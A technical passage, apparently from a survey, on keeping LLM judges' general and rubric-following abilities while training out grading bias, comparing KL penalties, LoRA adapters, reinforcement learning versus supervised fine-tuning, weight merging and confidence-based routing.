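The entropy $H(\pi_0)$ is fixed, so training on these answers penalises the judge for departing from the starting model on ordinary prompts.

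Mixing instruction-following examples into the bias training preserves only the skills those examples cover. Tasks such as writing letters and translating would help preserve general instruction-following, but preserving rubric adherence requires grading prompts with varied criteria, scales and output formats.

#### A KL penalty

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty already, but it usually applies to the prompts used in training. For a judge, these are the prompts on which the starting model is biased, so the penalty also protects the bias. Suppose a text deserves a 3, and the starting model gives 4 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1. With a reward of 1 for the right score and 0 for the wrong one, the best trained model multiplies the probability of a 3 by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales:

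| Weight of the penalty, $\beta$ | Probability of the right score after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% |

A KL penalty strong enough to keep the judge close to its starting point would leave most of the bias in place. A team can instead apply a weak penalty to grading prompts and a strong one to ordinary prompts, where it wants no change. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the penalty in any of the experiments described earlier, so their results don't show what it preserved.

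#### Low-rank adapters

LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ has equally few rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. This limits the kinds of change that training can make but not their size, so a small adapter can still alter a model's behaviour a great deal.

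The more dependable benefit is that a user can switch the adapter off for everything except grading, which leaves the model's general instruction-following unchanged. This does not protect rubric adherence, because the adapter is active whenever the model grades.

#### Learning from the model's own replies

Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's explanations changes the judge's verdicts, but it also teaches the judge GPT-4's wording, length and layout, none of which makes a verdict correct. Reinforcement learning rewards replies that the judge wrote itself, so it is less likely to change these features.

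A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $C$ be the set of replies with the right verdict, and suppose the starting model produces one with probability $\pi_0(C)$. Any judge $q$ that is always right satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) \geq -\log \pi_0(C).$$

The two sides are equal if $q$ keeps the starting model's correct replies in their original proportions and drops the rest. If the starting model is right 40% of the time, the smallest possible distance is 0.92. Now suppose a judge copies a teacher whose explanations are 200 tokens long and differ from the starting model's by an average of 0.5 per token. Its distance is about 100, even if the verdicts are the same.

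In practice, reinforcement learning doesn't find this minimum exactly, and staying close to the starting model on grading prompts doesn't guarantee that the model behaves as before on other prompts. The advantage also comes more from training on the model's own replies than from the algorithm. A team could aim for the same minimum with supervised fine-tuning by sampling several replies from the starting model and training on those with the right verdict.

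The available comparison shows no advantage for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning. In the 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, a Qwen2.5-7B judge with supervised fine-tuning on OffsetBias averaged about 64% on the four judge benchmarks, and one with bias-aware reinforcement learning averaged 62%. The two judges were trained on different data, which may have affected their scores, and the benchmarks don't measure general instruction-following.

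#### Merging a judge with an assistant

A team can also average the weights of the trained judge and the assistant it started from, as other researchers have done with models from before and after general post-training. Suppose the assistant has the lowest possible loss on ordinary tasks, the judge has the lowest possible loss on grading, and both losses are roughly quadratic between them. If the judge makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the average, the merged model has about $\lambda^2$ of the judge's extra loss on ordinary tasks and $(1-\lambda)^2$ of the assistant's extra loss on grading. An equal average ($\lambda = 0.5$) therefore leaves about a quarter of each extra loss.

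The approximation is most plausible when training has moved the weights only a little. A lower grading loss doesn't guarantee less bias, so the merged model needs all of the tests above. Because merging needs no further training, a team can try several values of $\lambda$ and choose one using prompts that aren't in the final test.

### Training judging and general ability together

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) presents practice at judging as a way to build other abilities, whereas the remedies above are designed around the risk that it weakens them. It describes training Qwen2.5-32B as a judge in two stages, starting from the base model rather than the released Instruct version. On seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and chat, the resulting judge scored comparably to the Instruct version. The paper attributes this to training that requires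 the model to analyse a user's request in detail and criticise the answers.

The result suggests that a good judge can also be a capable general model, but it's weaker evidence that judge training produced the general ability. A base model already has much of the knowledge that such benchmarks test, so the gain from training has to be measured against the base model's scores, not the Instruct version's. The two chat benchmarks, AlignBench and MT-Bench, are more informative because a base model may not respond to a request at all. However, MT-Bench uses a language model to grade answers, so its results can have the same biases that judge training is meant to remove.

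None of the seven benchmarks consists of instructions that a program can check, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training against bias. A judge may follow requests better if it learns to analyse them carefully, but may not if it learns to reject every answer with a citation.

### When a judge only has to judge

One could reply to all these concerns that a dedicated judge doesn't need to chat. The DeBERTa result supports this, since that model couldn't generate text but judged nearly as well as JudgeLM on JudgeLM's own test.

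That example also shows that the reply holds only when the criteria, the scale and the output format stay fixed and the texts resemble the training data. A classifier may be enough in that situation, and it can't overuse certain score digits because it doesn't generate them. People choose a language model as a judge largely because they can change the criteria in plain language, which depends on the model following the rubric. Losing letter-writing skill doesn't harm a grader as long as it can still follow a new rubric.

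The two kinds of loss may also be hard to separate. A judge has to understand a complicated request to decide whether an answer follows it, and the same understanding helps a model carry out the request. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites conflicting evidence on how closely the two skills are related. Tan and colleagues found a strong correlation between answering well and judging well, while Zeng and colleagues argue that the abilities don't necessarily align. Both groups compared results for whole datasets, which can't show whether a model misjudges the particular questions it can't answer.

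The reply does not hold when the same model serves as both judge and assistant, unless an adapter separates the two roles. It also weakens over time, as new models produce answers unlike those in the training data.

A team can limit the damage by using the specialised judge only where it is confident. Huang and colleagues compared the uncertainty of the judge's output with that of its starting model, and sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. JudgeLM's average result over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 achieved when it graded every case. But confidence is a poor guide to bias, because a judge that gives nearly every text a 4 may do so with high confidence.
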